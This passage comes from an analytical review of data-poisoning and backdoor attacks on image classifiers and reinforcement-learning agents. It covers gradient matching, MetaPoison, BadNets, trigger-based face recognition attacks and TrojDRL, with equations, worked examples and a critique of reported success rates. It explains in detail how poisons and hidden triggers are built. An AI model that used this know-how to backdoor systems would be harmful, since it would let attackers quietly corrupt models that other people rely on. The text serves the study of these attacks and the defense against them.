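The first line is ordinary training on clean data $X_c$ and poisons $X_p$, with learning rate $\alpha$. The loss $L_{adv}(\theta_2)$ is low if the resulting network puts the target in the base class. Because the poisons influenced both training steps, the attacker can differentiate back through those steps to find how each poison pixel should change to lower this loss. The size of the change depends on $\beta$.

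Poisons made this way on one surrogate worked only on that surrogate at that point in its training. To make poisons that would work at any point in the victim's training, Huang and colleagues averaged over 24 surrogates, each at a different stage. They trained the surrogates a little further after every update to the poisons and restarted each one with new random weights when it finished training.

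Huang and colleagues first repeated Shafahi and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment. MetaPoison reached 100 per cent success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images, without overlaying a faint copy of the target on the poisons. The poisons didn't collide with the target in feature space or even lie among the target's class, but training moved the target across the decision boundary.

They then trained victim networks from scratch. For each pair of classes, they attacked 10 targets and trained six networks on each set of poisons. With 1 per cent of the training set poisoned, success ranged from 40 to 90 per cent, depending on the architecture and the classes. Feature collision never succeeded in the same test. MetaPoison's poisons made on a ResNet, a design with shortcuts between layers, also worked over 70 per cent of the time on other architectures, but those made on the older VGG design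 did much worse on the ResNet.

Because the method uses the attacker's loss directly, attackers can adapt it to other goals. In one test, Huang and colleagues altered bird images so that the network would no longer recognise a particular bird. All 20 networks misclassified it, though 10 per cent of the training set was poisoned. Someone might similarly upload doctored portraits to avoid being recognised later.

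### Matching gradients

An attacker with no restrictions would add the target to the training set with the wrong label, so that each training step pushed the network's parameters towards the wrong answer. In Witches' Brew, the attacker makes correctly labelled poisons that push the parameters in nearly the same direction.

Let $L_{adv}(\theta)$ be the network's loss on the target if the target carried the base class's label, and let $g_{adv}$ be its gradient with respect to the parameters. The victim knows nothing about this loss and takes an ordinary training step from $\theta$ to $\theta - \alpha g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the training loss. For a small step,

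$$L_{adv}(\theta - \alpha g) \;\approx\; L_{adv}(\theta) - \alpha\,\langle g_{adv}, g\rangle \;=\; L_{adv}(\theta) - \alpha\,\|g_{adv}\|\,\|g\|\cos\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is the angle between the two gradients. Its cosine, the *cosine similarity*, is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The learning rate and the two lengths are positive. So whenever the cosine is positive, a step that lowers the victim's loss lowers the attacker's loss too.

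The approximation breaks down for large steps, because $g_{adv}$ itself changes along the way. If $\Lambda$ is the fastest rate at which it can change, the attacker's loss is certain to fall when

$$\alpha\Lambda < \frac{\|g_{adv}\|}{\|g\|}\cos\gamma$$

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) proved that if this condition keeps holding and the cosine stays above some positive value, $g_{adv}$ shrinks to zero. (The ratio of the gradients is inverted in the proposition but correct in the proof.) Training then approaches a point where the attacker's loss has levelled off, but that loss may still be too high to change the target's class.

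The attacker takes one network already trained on clean data, keeps its parameters fixed, and adjusts the poisons to minimise

$$\mathcal{B} = 1 - \frac{\langle g_{adv}, g_p\rangle}{\|g_{adv}\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

where $g_p$ is the sum of the poisons' gradients under their correct labels. This takes in the parameters of every layer, whereas feature collision looks only at the output of the last hidden layer.

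A classifier with two parameters shows the effect. It computes the score $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with weights $(1, -1)$, and outputs "frog" if the score is positive and "airplane" otherwise. Its loss on an image labelled "frog" is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$. The target is an airplane at $(1, 2)$ with a score of −1, so the classifier classifies it correctly. The attacker's loss, which is the loss on the target when labelled "frog", is 1.313, and its gradient with respect to the weights is $(-0.731, -1.462)$.

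A clean frog at $(2, -1)$ has the gradient $(-0.095, 0.047)$, which is at right angles to the attacker's, so training on it doesn't change the target's score. If the attacker may change each input by at most 1, the highest possible cosine between the poison's gradient and the attacker's is 0.447, and moving the frog to $(2, 0)$ achieves it. The poison's gradient is then $(-0.238, 0)$. With a learning rate of 1, one training step on the poison changes the weights to $(1.238, -1)$, raises the target's score to −0.762, and lowers the attacker's loss to 1.145. After twelve steps on this poison alone, the classifier classifies the target as a frog, and it has correctly classified the poison as a frog throughout.

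The cosine ignores the gradients' lengths. Poisons at $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$ would score just as well as the one at $(2, 0)$, although their gradients have lengths of 0.27 and 0.14 and the first would move the weights almost twice as far per step as the second. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) criticises gradient matching on this point and adds a term for the length. Geiping and colleagues had already tried matching both length and direction. This worked better for very thin networks, but on a normal ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, it cut the success rate from 91 to 61 per cent. Researchers have since adapted gradient matching to triggers and to reinforcement learning.

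In real training, most of the gradient comes from clean images, and clean airplane images push the target back towards its own class. The attacker also aligns the gradients for only one setting of the parameters, while the victim's network passes through thousands of others. Geiping and colleagues therefore measured the cosine between the gradients during training. It started positive and turned negative in a clean run, but stayed slightly positive to the end of a poisoned run.

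On CIFAR-10 they compared the attacks on victims trained from scratch, with 1 per cent of the images poisoned:

| Attack | Small six-layer network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 52.5% | 1.25% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 42.5% |
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90% |

Feature collision can evidently work against a shallow network trained from scratch, even though it failed completely in Huang and colleagues' test. Most attacks on the small network could change pixels by up to 32 levels out of 255, and those on ResNet-18 by up to 16, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

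Victims commonly crop and flip their images at random during training. This reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 100 to 32.5 per cent, but only to 91 per cent when the attacker also applied random crops and flips while computing the poisons.

Because gradient matching needs only one trained network and the poisoned images, it also works at the scale of ImageNet. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would need over 500 days on one graphics processor to poison ImageNet, while their own attack took under four hours. With 0.05 per cent of the images poisoned and no pixel changed by more than 8 levels, a newly trained ResNet-18 put the target in the base class 80 per cent of the time. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each class makes up about 0.1 per cent of the data. The attacker had therefore altered roughly half of the images in the base class, and practically all of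 them in the experiments at 0.1 per cent.

### Tests on a commercial training service

Both groups tried their poisons on Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a classifier on images a customer uploads and doesn't reveal the architecture or training method. Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with poisons made on a ResNet and trained 20 models, two for each of 10 birds. With 0.5 per cent of the images poisoned, slightly over 15 per cent of the attacks (three or four of the 20) succeeded.

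Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned version of ImageNet to make the service classify one image of an otter as a Labrador. They allowed pixel changes of up to 32 levels, more than in their other ImageNet tests. "Labrador" was among the top five predictions in all five trained models and the top prediction in one. These tests show that an attacker can influence a system without knowing how it works, though at a much lower success rate than in the laboratory. Both tests date from 2020 and used the same service.

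### Newer tests and newer networks

In a 2025 study, revised in September 2026, Xu and colleagues tested gradient matching again with far more computing power. They tried to make networks misclassify 100 airplane images as each of the other nine CIFAR-10 classes, and trained eight networks per attempt. The average success rate was 79 per cent, but few attempts were near that average. All eight networks gave the attacker's answer in 59 per cent of attempts, while fewer than 40 per cent of the networks did so in 17 per cent of attempts.

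Xu and colleagues could partly predict which targets would be harder to attack. They trained clean networks from many random starts and recorded how often, over all epochs, each test image was classified correctly. Among airplanes, the attack succeeded 47 per cent of the time on the 50 images classified correctly most often and 94 per cent on the 50 classified correctly least often. Some of that gap may be spurious, because clean networks already misclassify some of the difficult images. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of target and base class, a clean model predicted the attacker's intended class. Xu and colleagues dropped these combinations from a later analysis but don't mention dropping them here.

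The gap depends on how much of the data the attacker can poison. For dogs, the figures were 96 and 99 per cent with 1 per cent of the data poisoned, but 26 and 66 per cent with 0.1 per cent poisoned. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of 500 images each, a good record gave no consistent protection. Xu and colleagues attribute this to networks that hadn't learned the classes well.

Gradient matching therefore still works, at least on the networks tested, which were ResNet-18 and two versions of VGG, designs from 2014 and 2015. The attacker in those tests also knows the training data and the architecture. Many newer vision systems are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and the evidence on those is indirect. *Megatron* (2024) reports that trigger attacks designed for older image networks can work less well on transformers, and proposes one built for them. *CBV*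 (2026) poisons models that handle images and text together, without any knowledge of the victim's network, but it also uses a trigger. Neither result shows how often an attacker could make a large pretrained model misclassify one unaltered image.

### How few targets and trainings there were

| Experiment | Targets | Trainings |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, fine-tuning | 50 frogs | 1 on each of 8 networks |
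| Aghakhani and colleagues, all class pairs | 50 images, 9 base classes each | 1 on each of 8 networks |
| Huang and colleagues, from scratch | 10 per class pair | 6 per target |
| Geiping and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8 per target |
| Geiping and colleagues, ImageNet | 10 | 1 per target |
| Xu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 images, 9 base classes each | 8 per combination |

The 80 per cent success rate on ImageNet comes from eight successes in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of about 44 to 97 per cent.

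Training more networks on the same ten targets improves the estimated success rate less than it seems to, because the attack almost always succeeds on some targets and almost never on others. Geiping and colleagues' 32.5 per cent success rate for unprepared poisons comes from 80 training runs. If these were independent trials, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points. They report 12, because they calculate it from the ten targets' averages. With standard errors calculated this way, gradient matching's lead over MetaPoison on ResNet-18 is still far too large to be chance, but its lead over Bullseye Polytope on the small network, 86 against 79 per cent, could easily be due to chance.

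The choice of classes matters less than the choice of target image, at least for Bullseye Polytope. Zhu and colleagues tried only to make classifiers mistake frogs for ships. Aghakhani and colleagues started with the same pair of classes, and when they tested all 90 pairs, their attack's success rate fell from 47 to 41 per cent.

Ten targets are enough to show that correctly labelled images can make a newly trained ImageNet classifier misclassify an unaltered photograph, but not how often a real attacker would succeed. The attacker in these experiments usually has the victim's training data or something close to it, and most of the poisons reach the victim. Geiping and colleagues also tested the attack on victims who collect only part of the poisoned dataset. It succeeded in all five runs with half of the images missing, and in three of five with 70 per cent missing.

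## Experiments on triggers in image classifiers

Gradient matching and similar attacks change a network's classification of one photograph that the attacker already has, whereas a trigger also works on photographs taken after training. The first backdoor experiments relied on mislabeled training images. Later attacks used correctly labeled images, and eventually attackers also kept the trigger out of the training images, using methods from Poison Frogs and its successors.

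### Stamped and mislabelled images

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) assumed that a user outsources training to the attacker and checks only the accuracy of the finished network.

Their first experiment used handwritten digits. They lit up one pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the originals, and added the altered copies to the training set under a wrong label. They tried all 90 combinations of true digit and wrong label. In every one, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label to at least 99.9 per cent of new digits with the bright pixel, while its error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a more complicated version, the pixel was meant to make the classifier label every digit as the next one up, such as a 3 as a 4, and it did so over 99 per cent of the time. The attack still worked when altered copies made up only 10 per cent of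 the training set.

Gu and colleagues then tested triggers on a detector that sorts American road signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Depending on the trigger, the network classified 90 to 94 per cent of the marked stop signs as speed limits. They also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95 per cent confidence.

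Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0 per cent for an unpoisoned network and 87.1 to 90.2 per cent for the three poisoned ones. But the network with the bomb trigger recognised only 76 per cent of clean speed-limit signs, against 88 per cent for the unpoisoned network. A user who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

A backdoor can also survive some retraining. Gu and colleagues took a poisoned network trained on American traffic signs and retrained its last three layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9 per cent on clean signs and 61.6 per cent on signs with the trigger. A network derived from an unpoisoned one scored 72.7 and 70.2 per cent, so the trigger by itself did little harm. The 25-percentage-point drop reported in the abstract matches a version in which the attacker had multiplied certain weights by 20, which also lowered accuracy on clean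 signs to 68.3 per cent.

### About fifty faces

An attacker doesn't need to control the training. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an insider who can slip a few pictures into the training set of a face recognition system, but knows neither the network nor the rest of the data. The insider wants the system to mistake other people for a chosen person, such as an employee with access to the whole building. The researchers used a dataset of about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people, and counted an attack as successful only if the network identified the chosen person with more than 85 per cent confidence.

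Adding 57 pictures of various faces with a pair of purple sunglasses pasted on, all labelled as one chosen person, to the training set was enough to make the network identify about 90 per cent of new faces with those sunglasses as that person. Different glasses never had this effect. Accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.5 and 98 per cent, compared with 97.83 per cent for a network trained on clean data.

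The 57 poisoned pictures were about one in 10,000 of the 600,000 in the collection, but this fraction understates how concentrated they were. The collection holds roughly 470 pictures per person, so the poisons made up about a tenth of the pictures under the chosen person's name. The training procedure drew 90 pictures of each person in every pass, so each pass would have included about ten poisons among that person's pictures.

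Chen and colleagues also made the trigger fainter by averaging it with the photograph, as Shafahi and colleagues later did with their overlay. With 115 poisons containing a random pattern at 20 per cent opacity, the attack succeeded 54 per cent of the time when the test images carried the pattern at the same opacity and 97 per cent when they carried it at 50 per cent. The attacker can therefore use a faint trigger in training, where somebody may inspect the images, and a stronger one later. The success rate also varied between triggers. With 57 poisons, it exceeded 90 per cent for faint purple sunglasses but reached only 7 per cent for large black-framed glasses.

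In a trial with real glasses, five friends were each photographed five times in sunglasses and five times in reading glasses. Chen and colleagues tested the attack on one person at a time, after poisoning the training set with photographs of the other four and some digitally edited pictures. With 40 poisons, the attack worked in all five sunglasses photographs of two people. For the other three, it failed in some photographs even with 200 poisons. Reading glasses were harder to use, but with 80 poisons they worked in at least one photograph of each person.

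Changes smaller than a different face can also make a trigger fail. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, showed that attacks with a fixed trigger are vulnerable when the trigger's appearance or position at test time differs from what was used in training. But Li et al. (2024), in *Forging the Unforgeable*, found that a different trigger can sometimes produce the same behaviour as the planted one. So if a few other pairs of glasses fail, that doesn't prove that only the pair used in training works.

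### Altering a finished network

*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) presents an attack for cases where the attacker can download a trained network but not its training data. The attacker alters the network and publishes the altered copy, without poisoning any data the victim trains on.

The attacker first picks a region for the trigger, such as a small logo shape in a corner, and a neuron in a middle layer that responds strongly to that region. The attacker then optimises the pixels in the region to maximise the neuron's output, which rose from 0 to 107 in one face recognition network. Next, the attacker makes substitute training data by adjusting an average face until the network confidently identifies it as a particular person, and repeats this for each person the network knows. The resulting images usually look nothing like the people concerned. Finally,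 the attacker retrains the later layers on two copies of each image, one without the trigger and labelled as the original person, and one with the trigger and labelled as the person to be impersonated.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 75.4% | 72.8% | 95.5% |
| Spoken digits | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Age from a photograph | 55.6% | 55.4% | 100% |
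| Attitude of a sentence | 75.5% | 72.0% | 90.8% |

Liu and colleagues also altered a network that steers a car in a driving game, so that the car ran off the road when a particular sign stood beside it. (They say that even a very complex network takes less than a day, but their timings for the face network add up to 87 hours on a laptop.)

Without the original training data, the attacker can't freely choose the trigger. An arbitrary logo affects most neurons slightly and none strongly. Retraining would have to enlarge many weights at once for the logo to change the network's answer, which would make the network less accurate on ordinary inputs. In BadNets, the network can learn to detect any pattern because it trains on the pattern together with the real data.

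### Why networks learn triggers

Gu and colleagues found trigger detectors inside their networks. In the digit networks, some filters in the first layer appeared to respond to the bright pixel alone. In the road sign networks, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present, and the same neurons still responded to it after retraining on Swedish signs.

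Ordinary training produces these detectors because the trigger predicts the label better than anything else in the image. If an attacker adds a small pattern to 75 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, mostly cats and trucks, and labels them all "bird", the pattern matches that label every time. A natural clue such as blue sky might appear in 8,000 images, of which 2,500 show birds, so it is right less than a third of the time. The network could instead memorise the 75 images, but that would take 75 exceptions instead of one rule. In an appendix to *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Turner, Tsipras and Mądry repeated the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 and found that about 75 mislabelled images were enough for it to work.

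The arithmetic of training shows why so few can outweigh so many. Let a network's score for "bird" be

$$s = c + w a$$

where $c$ is the score from the content of the image, $a$ is 1 if the pattern is present and 0 if not, and $w$ is the weight of the pattern, which starts at 0. The network's probability for "bird" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. An ordinary cat has a content score of −4, which gives a probability of 1.8 per cent. When an image with the pattern and the label "bird" comes up in training, one step raises $w$ by

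$$\Delta w = \frac{\alpha}{B}\left(1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $B$ the number of images in a batch. With a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 50, each mislabelled cat initially adds 0.00196, and 75 of them add about 0.15 in one pass through the data. The 49,925 clean images don't contain the pattern, so they leave $w$ alone. After 100 passes $w$ is about 6.2, and a new cat with the pattern scores 2.2 and has a 90 per cent chance of being a "bird".

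For the same reason, accuracy on clean images can't reveal the backdoor. An image without the pattern has $a = 0$, so its score is $c$ whether $w$ is 0 or 6.2. Real networks share weights between the trigger and everything else, which may be why Gu and colleagues' poisoned network lost accuracy on speed-limit signs. But such a loss need not be noticeable.

### Triggers on correctly labelled images

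Anyone who looks at mislabelled poisons can easily spot them. Stamping the trigger only on images that already belong to the base class avoids the mislabelling, but it hardly works. Turner and colleagues tried this on each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, stamping 1,250 images, a quarter of the class's training images. The network assigned more than half of the test images from other classes to the stamped class in only one of the ten cases. The researchers conclude that the network can already classify a stamped bird by its content, so it barely needs the pattern.

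In the model above, a clean bird with a content score of 4 already has a 98.2 per cent probability of being a "bird". It therefore pushes $w$ up only about one fifty-fifth as hard as a mislabelled cat does. The table gives the result of 100 passes with 75 stamped images of each kind, keeping the content scores fixed:

| Stamped images, all labelled "bird" | Content score | Final $w$ | Chance that a new stamped cat is a "bird" |
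|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | −4 | 6.2 | 90% |
| Ordinary birds | 4 | 0.24 | 2% |
| Birds too blurred to recognise | 0 | 2.6 | 20% |
| Birds altered so that the network sees cats | −4 | 6.2 | 90% |

The last row is essentially Turner and colleagues' solution. Before adding the trigger, they changed each base-class image slightly in the direction that most increased the error of a separate, already trained network. A person could still see a bird in the image, but a network could no longer easily classify it. They limited the total change to the equivalent of shifting every colour value by about 5 levels out of 255. Their second method used an image generator to blend each image a fifth of the way towards one from another class.

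With 75 altered images, the first method achieved more than 50 per cent success against half of the classes. It generally beat the image generator. Turner and colleagues suggest that this is because the generator's blended images are blurry and lack clear features, so the network only needs to rely weakly on the trigger. Images altered by the first method contain features of a wrong class, which the trigger has to outweigh, as it will at test time. The third and fourth rows of the table show the same difference. Tests with random noise supported this explanation. Adding a little noise to the poisons strengthened the attack, but adding a lot ruined it by wiping out the features.

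Two more observations support the idea that the network relies on the trigger because the rest of the image is hard to learn. Throughout training, the network's loss was low on the poisons but high on the same images without the trigger. And when Turner and colleagues poisoned all 5,000 images of a class, the network learned to recognise only the trigger, so it misclassified the entire class whenever the trigger was absent.

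Random cropping and flipping during training made a trigger in one corner useless, since it often moved or disappeared. With the trigger in all four corners, the attack worked better with cropping and flipping than without. Turner and colleagues also replaced the black-and-white pattern with a fainter one that changes pixels by only 16 levels. With 300 poisoned images per class, this attack was generally successful, particularly when they used the full-strength pattern on the test images. For every class where the faint pattern had worked more than 20 per cent of the time, the full-strength pattern worked nearly always.

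### Keeping the trigger out of the training data

Even a faint pattern is in the training images for someone to find. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, removed it by adapting the poison frog attack. Their poison looks like an image from the base class but collides in feature space with an image that carries the trigger:

$$\min_z \; \|f(z) - f(\tilde{s})\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - b\|_\infty < \varepsilon$$

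Here $b$ is the base image, and $\tilde{s}$ is an image from the *source class* (the class the attacker wants misclassified) with the trigger pasted on. Each pixel of the poison $z$ must differ from the base by less than $\varepsilon$ levels, where $\varepsilon$ is usually 16.

A poison that collides with one triggered image wouldn't help with others, so the attacker makes 100 or more poisons together. In each round, the procedure takes fresh source images, pastes the trigger at random positions, and pairs each poison with a triggered image nearby in feature space. Over thousands of rounds, the poisons spread out among triggered images in general.

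Saha and colleagues tested this on a network whose last layer the victim trains to distinguish two ImageNet classes, using 800 clean images of each class and 100 poisons. The trigger covered less than 2 per cent of the picture. Over ten random pairs of classes, accuracy on triggered source images was 98.7 per cent for clean networks and 43.7 per cent for poisoned ones. Since there are only two classes, the poisoned networks assigned about 56 per cent of the triggered images to the base class. BadNets-style poisons, which have wrong labels and a visible trigger, were only slightly more effective, reducing accuracy to 42.4 per cent.

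The attack weakened as the task got harder. With 20 classes, the model classified 69 per cent of triggered images from one source class as the base class, but only 31 per cent when the trigger had to work on images from any class. In a test where the attacker computed collisions at an earlier layer, accuracy on triggered images rose from 50 per cent when the victim trained one layer to 65 per cent when the victim trained three. The Poison Frogs attack had also become less effective when the victim trained more layers.

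Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, therefore replaced collisions with gradient matching, so that the attack works on victims who train from scratch. (The language-model study *Sleeper Agents* is separate work.) The attacker's loss is now an average over source images $x$ with the trigger $p$ added:

$$L_{adv}(\theta) = \operatorname{average}_x \; L\big(F(x + p;\theta),\, y_{base}\big)$$

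If the average is over a single image and $p$ is zero, this loss is the same as the one in Witches' Brew. The attacker matches gradients as before, and the trigger never appears in the training set.

Matching gradients on one clean surrogate network wasn't enough, so Souri and colleagues added two steps. They poisoned the base-class images with the largest gradients, since these influence training most, and they retrained the surrogate four times on the unfinished poisons to keep it closer to the victim's final network. They credit the two steps with raising the success rate by more than 250 per cent.

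On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 16 levels, the share of triggered source images that fell into the base class depended strongly on the number of poisons:

| Poisons among 50,000 images | Success rate on ResNet-18 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 25% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 250 | 72% |
| 500 | 85% |

With 500 poisoned images, accuracy on clean images fell only from 92.3 to 92.2 per cent. The attack succeeded 73 and 75 per cent of the time on two other architectures. In these tests the attacker knew the victim's architecture but not its starting weights. Souri and colleagues report that the attack also works against unknown architectures and on ImageNet.

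They describe Saha and colleagues' attack as effective only on hand-picked pairs of classes. Saha and colleagues' results don't support this, since accuracy on triggered images was 43.7 per cent for random pairs and 42.8 per cent for hand-picked ones. The criticism that the attack needs a known, fixed network is better founded.

### One photograph or a whole class

Since Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent use nearly the same method, they show fairly directly what an attacker gains and loses by using a trigger. Both change 500 correctly labelled images by up to 16 levels, and the victim trains a ResNet-18 from scratch:

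| | Witches' Brew | Sleeper Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Needed before training | The exact target image | A trigger and sample images from the source class |
| Needed at test time | Nothing | The trigger in every input to be misclassified |
| Inputs affected | One image | Any source-class image with the trigger |
| Success rate | 90% of attempts on a single target | 85% of triggered images |

The trigger therefore extends the attack from one image to a whole class without requiring more poisons. It also lets the attacker try again on the same network, since another photograph or angle may work if the first one fails.

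A backdoor still requires the attacker to add a trigger at test time, which isn't always possible. The contractor in the spam filter example can't add one to the competitor's bid, but can guess roughly what the bid will say. By contrast, someone trying to get past a face recognition camera can wear glasses as a trigger, but can't know exactly what picture the camera will take. Each use of a trigger also exposes it to anyone watching the inputs.

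Some attacks fall between the two types, affecting more than a single image without needing a trigger. Chen and colleagues added five copies of one man's photograph, each with slight random noise, under another person's name. In all ten such experiments, the network then misidentified the original photograph and 20 further noisy copies, with no accessory involved. Aghakhani and colleagues similarly made poisons against several views of one car.

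### Newer triggers and other routes

The triggers described so far look much the same on every image, but newer attacks often use triggers that vary from image to image. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one attack in which a second network designs a different trigger for each image, and another, WaNet, in which the trigger is a slight warping of the whole picture. *DeBackdoor* (2025) points out that such triggers get past detection methods that search for one pattern common to all inputs.

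The survey also covers attacks that, like Liu and colleagues', bypass the victim's training data. An attacker can publish a general-purpose image network with a backdoor, and classifiers that other developers build on the network may inherit it. Other attacks target the memory that stores a network's weights, and one planted a backdoor by flipping a single bit.

Trigger attacks now also target object detectors, where a sticker can make the system overlook an object. Abbasi and colleagues report that sunglasses, T-shirts and other everyday objects are effective triggers under many conditions, but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. Chen and colleagues had already found such sensitivity in tests with five volunteers.

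## Simulation experiments on triggers in reinforcement-learning policies

An attacker can plant a trigger in a classifier by stamping a pattern on some images and changing their labels. Reinforcement learning has no such labels, so the attacker has to make one action look better than the others whenever the trigger is present. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, did this to agents that play Atari games, and needed to alter only one in every 4,000 training steps. Later researchers replaced the stamped pattern with an opponent's movements or ordinary features of the agent's surroundings.

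### Actions and rewards in place of labels

A label gives the correct answer, whereas the action recorded during training is only what the agent chose, and the reward indicates how good that choice was. Relabelling a cat as a "bird" therefore corresponds to replacing the agent's action with the target action and rewarding that action.

Kiourti and colleagues consider two attackers, neither of whom can change the network or the training algorithm. The strong attacker runs the training for a customer and can alter the states, actions and rewards that pass between the agent and the environment. The weak attacker only supplies the environment and can alter states and rewards but not the agent's actions, and the customer can watch the training.

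The trigger is a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the upper left corner of the game screen, in a shade that is visible against the background. The attacker stamps it on the screen at regular intervals during training. On half of the stamped screens, the strong attacker changes the agent's action to the target action and sets the reward to +1. On the other half, the attacker substitutes some other action and sets the reward to −1. The weak attacker waits to see what the agent does, then gives +1 for the target action and −1 for anything else. Rewards in these experiments always lie between −1 and 1, so neither value is out of range. (One line of the main pseudocode alters the reward only after the target action, but the text and the reward routine both include the −1.)

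Neither version is a clean-label attack in the sense used for images. The weak attacker does not change the agent's actions, but an expert reading the log would still find a point awarded for a move that did not score.

### One poisoned time step

The agents learn by an actor-critic method. One network, the actor, is the policy, and a second, the critic, estimates the value of each state. After each step, training computes the advantage of the action from the return that followed it:

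$$A_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1} - V(s_t)$$

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose the ball is falling to the right of the paddle. The agent moves right 90 per cent of the time and left, the target action, 4 per cent of the time. Moving earns no immediate reward, and for simplicity the return from the next state is 3 whichever way the paddle moves. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the state's value is 0.99 × 3 = 2.97.

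Now the strong attacker stamps the patch, changes the action to "left" and sets the reward to +1. The return rises to 1 + 2.97 = 3.97. The critic has not been trained on the patch, so its estimate is still 2.97, and the advantage of moving left is +1. The policy computes its probabilities from a score for each action. Training raises the score for "left" by $\alpha A_t(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the current probability of moving left, and lowers every other action's score in proportion to that action's probability. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1, this step raises the probability of moving left from 4 to 4.8 per cent.

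But the critic learns too. If the attacker always chose "left" and always paid +1, the critic would come to expect a return of 3.97 whenever it saw the patch. The advantage of moving left would then be zero, and the policy would stop changing. The attacker would have taught the agent that the patch is good news, not that it should move left. The −1 rewards keep the state's value down, so that "left" continues to stand out:

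| What the attacker does at the patch | Value the critic learns | Advantage of "left" | Advantage of other actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always forces "left", pays +1 | 3.97 | 0 | Never tried |
| Forces "left" half the time; +1 for "left", −1 otherwise | 2.97 | +1 | −1 |
| Lets the agent choose; +1 for "left", −1 otherwise | 2.05 | +1.92 | −0.08 |
| Lets the agent choose; +1 for "left", otherwise no change | 3.01 | +0.96 | −0.04 |

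The last two rows assume that the agent still moves left only 4 per cent of the time. They show that the weak attack could work without the −1, because the agent's own choices supply the comparison, but that the −1 doubles the advantage of the target action. The larger advantage helps because the weak attacker has few chances at first. An agent that moved left on 4 per cent of 20,000 stamped screens would earn the +1 only 800 times, whereas the strong attacker arranges it 10,000 times.

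The example ignores how a wrong move affects later rewards. The two rewards differ by 2, so if moving left lost the agent more than 2 in future rewards, it would still do better to move right. *SleeperNets* (2024) describes earlier attacks on policies as static reward poisoning and replaces their fixed rewards with dynamic ones. In the Atari experiments, the loss of later rewards was probably small because, with only one step in 4,000 poisoned, the agent could usually move the paddle back before the ball arrived.

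### Results on six games

Kiourti and colleagues tested the attack on Breakout, Pong, Qbert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber. For the targeted attacks, they altered as few as 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025 per cent. With the patch on the screen, the poisoned agents took the target action 99 to 100 per cent of the time. The trigger accounts for most of that figure, because normal agents almost always spread their choices over several actions. However, the paper doesn't list how often normal agents took the target action in each game. Without the patch, the poisoned agents played about as well as normal ones.

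For Breakout, the researchers also measured how soon the agent came to harm. They picked a random moment in a game, kept the patch on the screen from then on, and counted the states until the agent lost a life:

| Breakout agent | Average with the patch | Average without the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attacker | 24 | 660 |
| Weak attacker | 26 | 621 |
| Untargeted attack | 20 | 741 |
| Normal agent | 723 | 613 |

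About 20 states pass between one bounce off the paddle and the next, so a poisoned agent typically missed the first or second ball. The normal agent did no worse with the patch than without it, so the patch does not simply confuse any network. The standard deviations without the patch are between 364 and 549, so the differences in the last column mean little. In these games, the weak attacker, who controlled only the screen and the score, did almost as much damage as the strong one.

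The standard deviations describe variation within games, not between separately trained agents. One training run took about 2.4 hours, so repeats were feasible, but the paper doesn't report how often training on the same poison produced a working backdoor.

In the untargeted version, the attacker wants the agent to act at random when the patch appears. The attacker replaces the agent's action with a random one and sets the reward to +1 regardless of which action is drawn. Each action gets an equal share of the reward, so training moves the policy towards equal probabilities across actions.

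The untargeted attack needed more poison than the targeted one. In Crazy Climber, the attacker altered 80,000 states, four times as many as in the smallest targeted attacks, and chose each action about 8,900 times. This is probably because the critic soon learns to predict the +1 at every patch, which shrinks the advantage of every action, as in the first row of the earlier table. Smaller patches also required more poison. But the untargeted backdoor did at least as much damage in Breakout as the targeted one, and it escaped a detection tool that had recovered the targeted attack's patch.

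### An earlier backdoor in a maze

In the 2019 version of TrojDRL, Kiourti and colleagues describe their attack as the first training-time trojan attack on deep reinforcement learning agents. (The version published in 2020 has a different subtitle, *Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*.) But Yang, Iyer and colleagues had already planted a backdoor in such an agent and made a similar claim in February 2019, in *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*. TrojDRL doesn't cite them. Kiourti and colleagues can still claim the first results on Atari games and the first with such a small share of poisoned training data.

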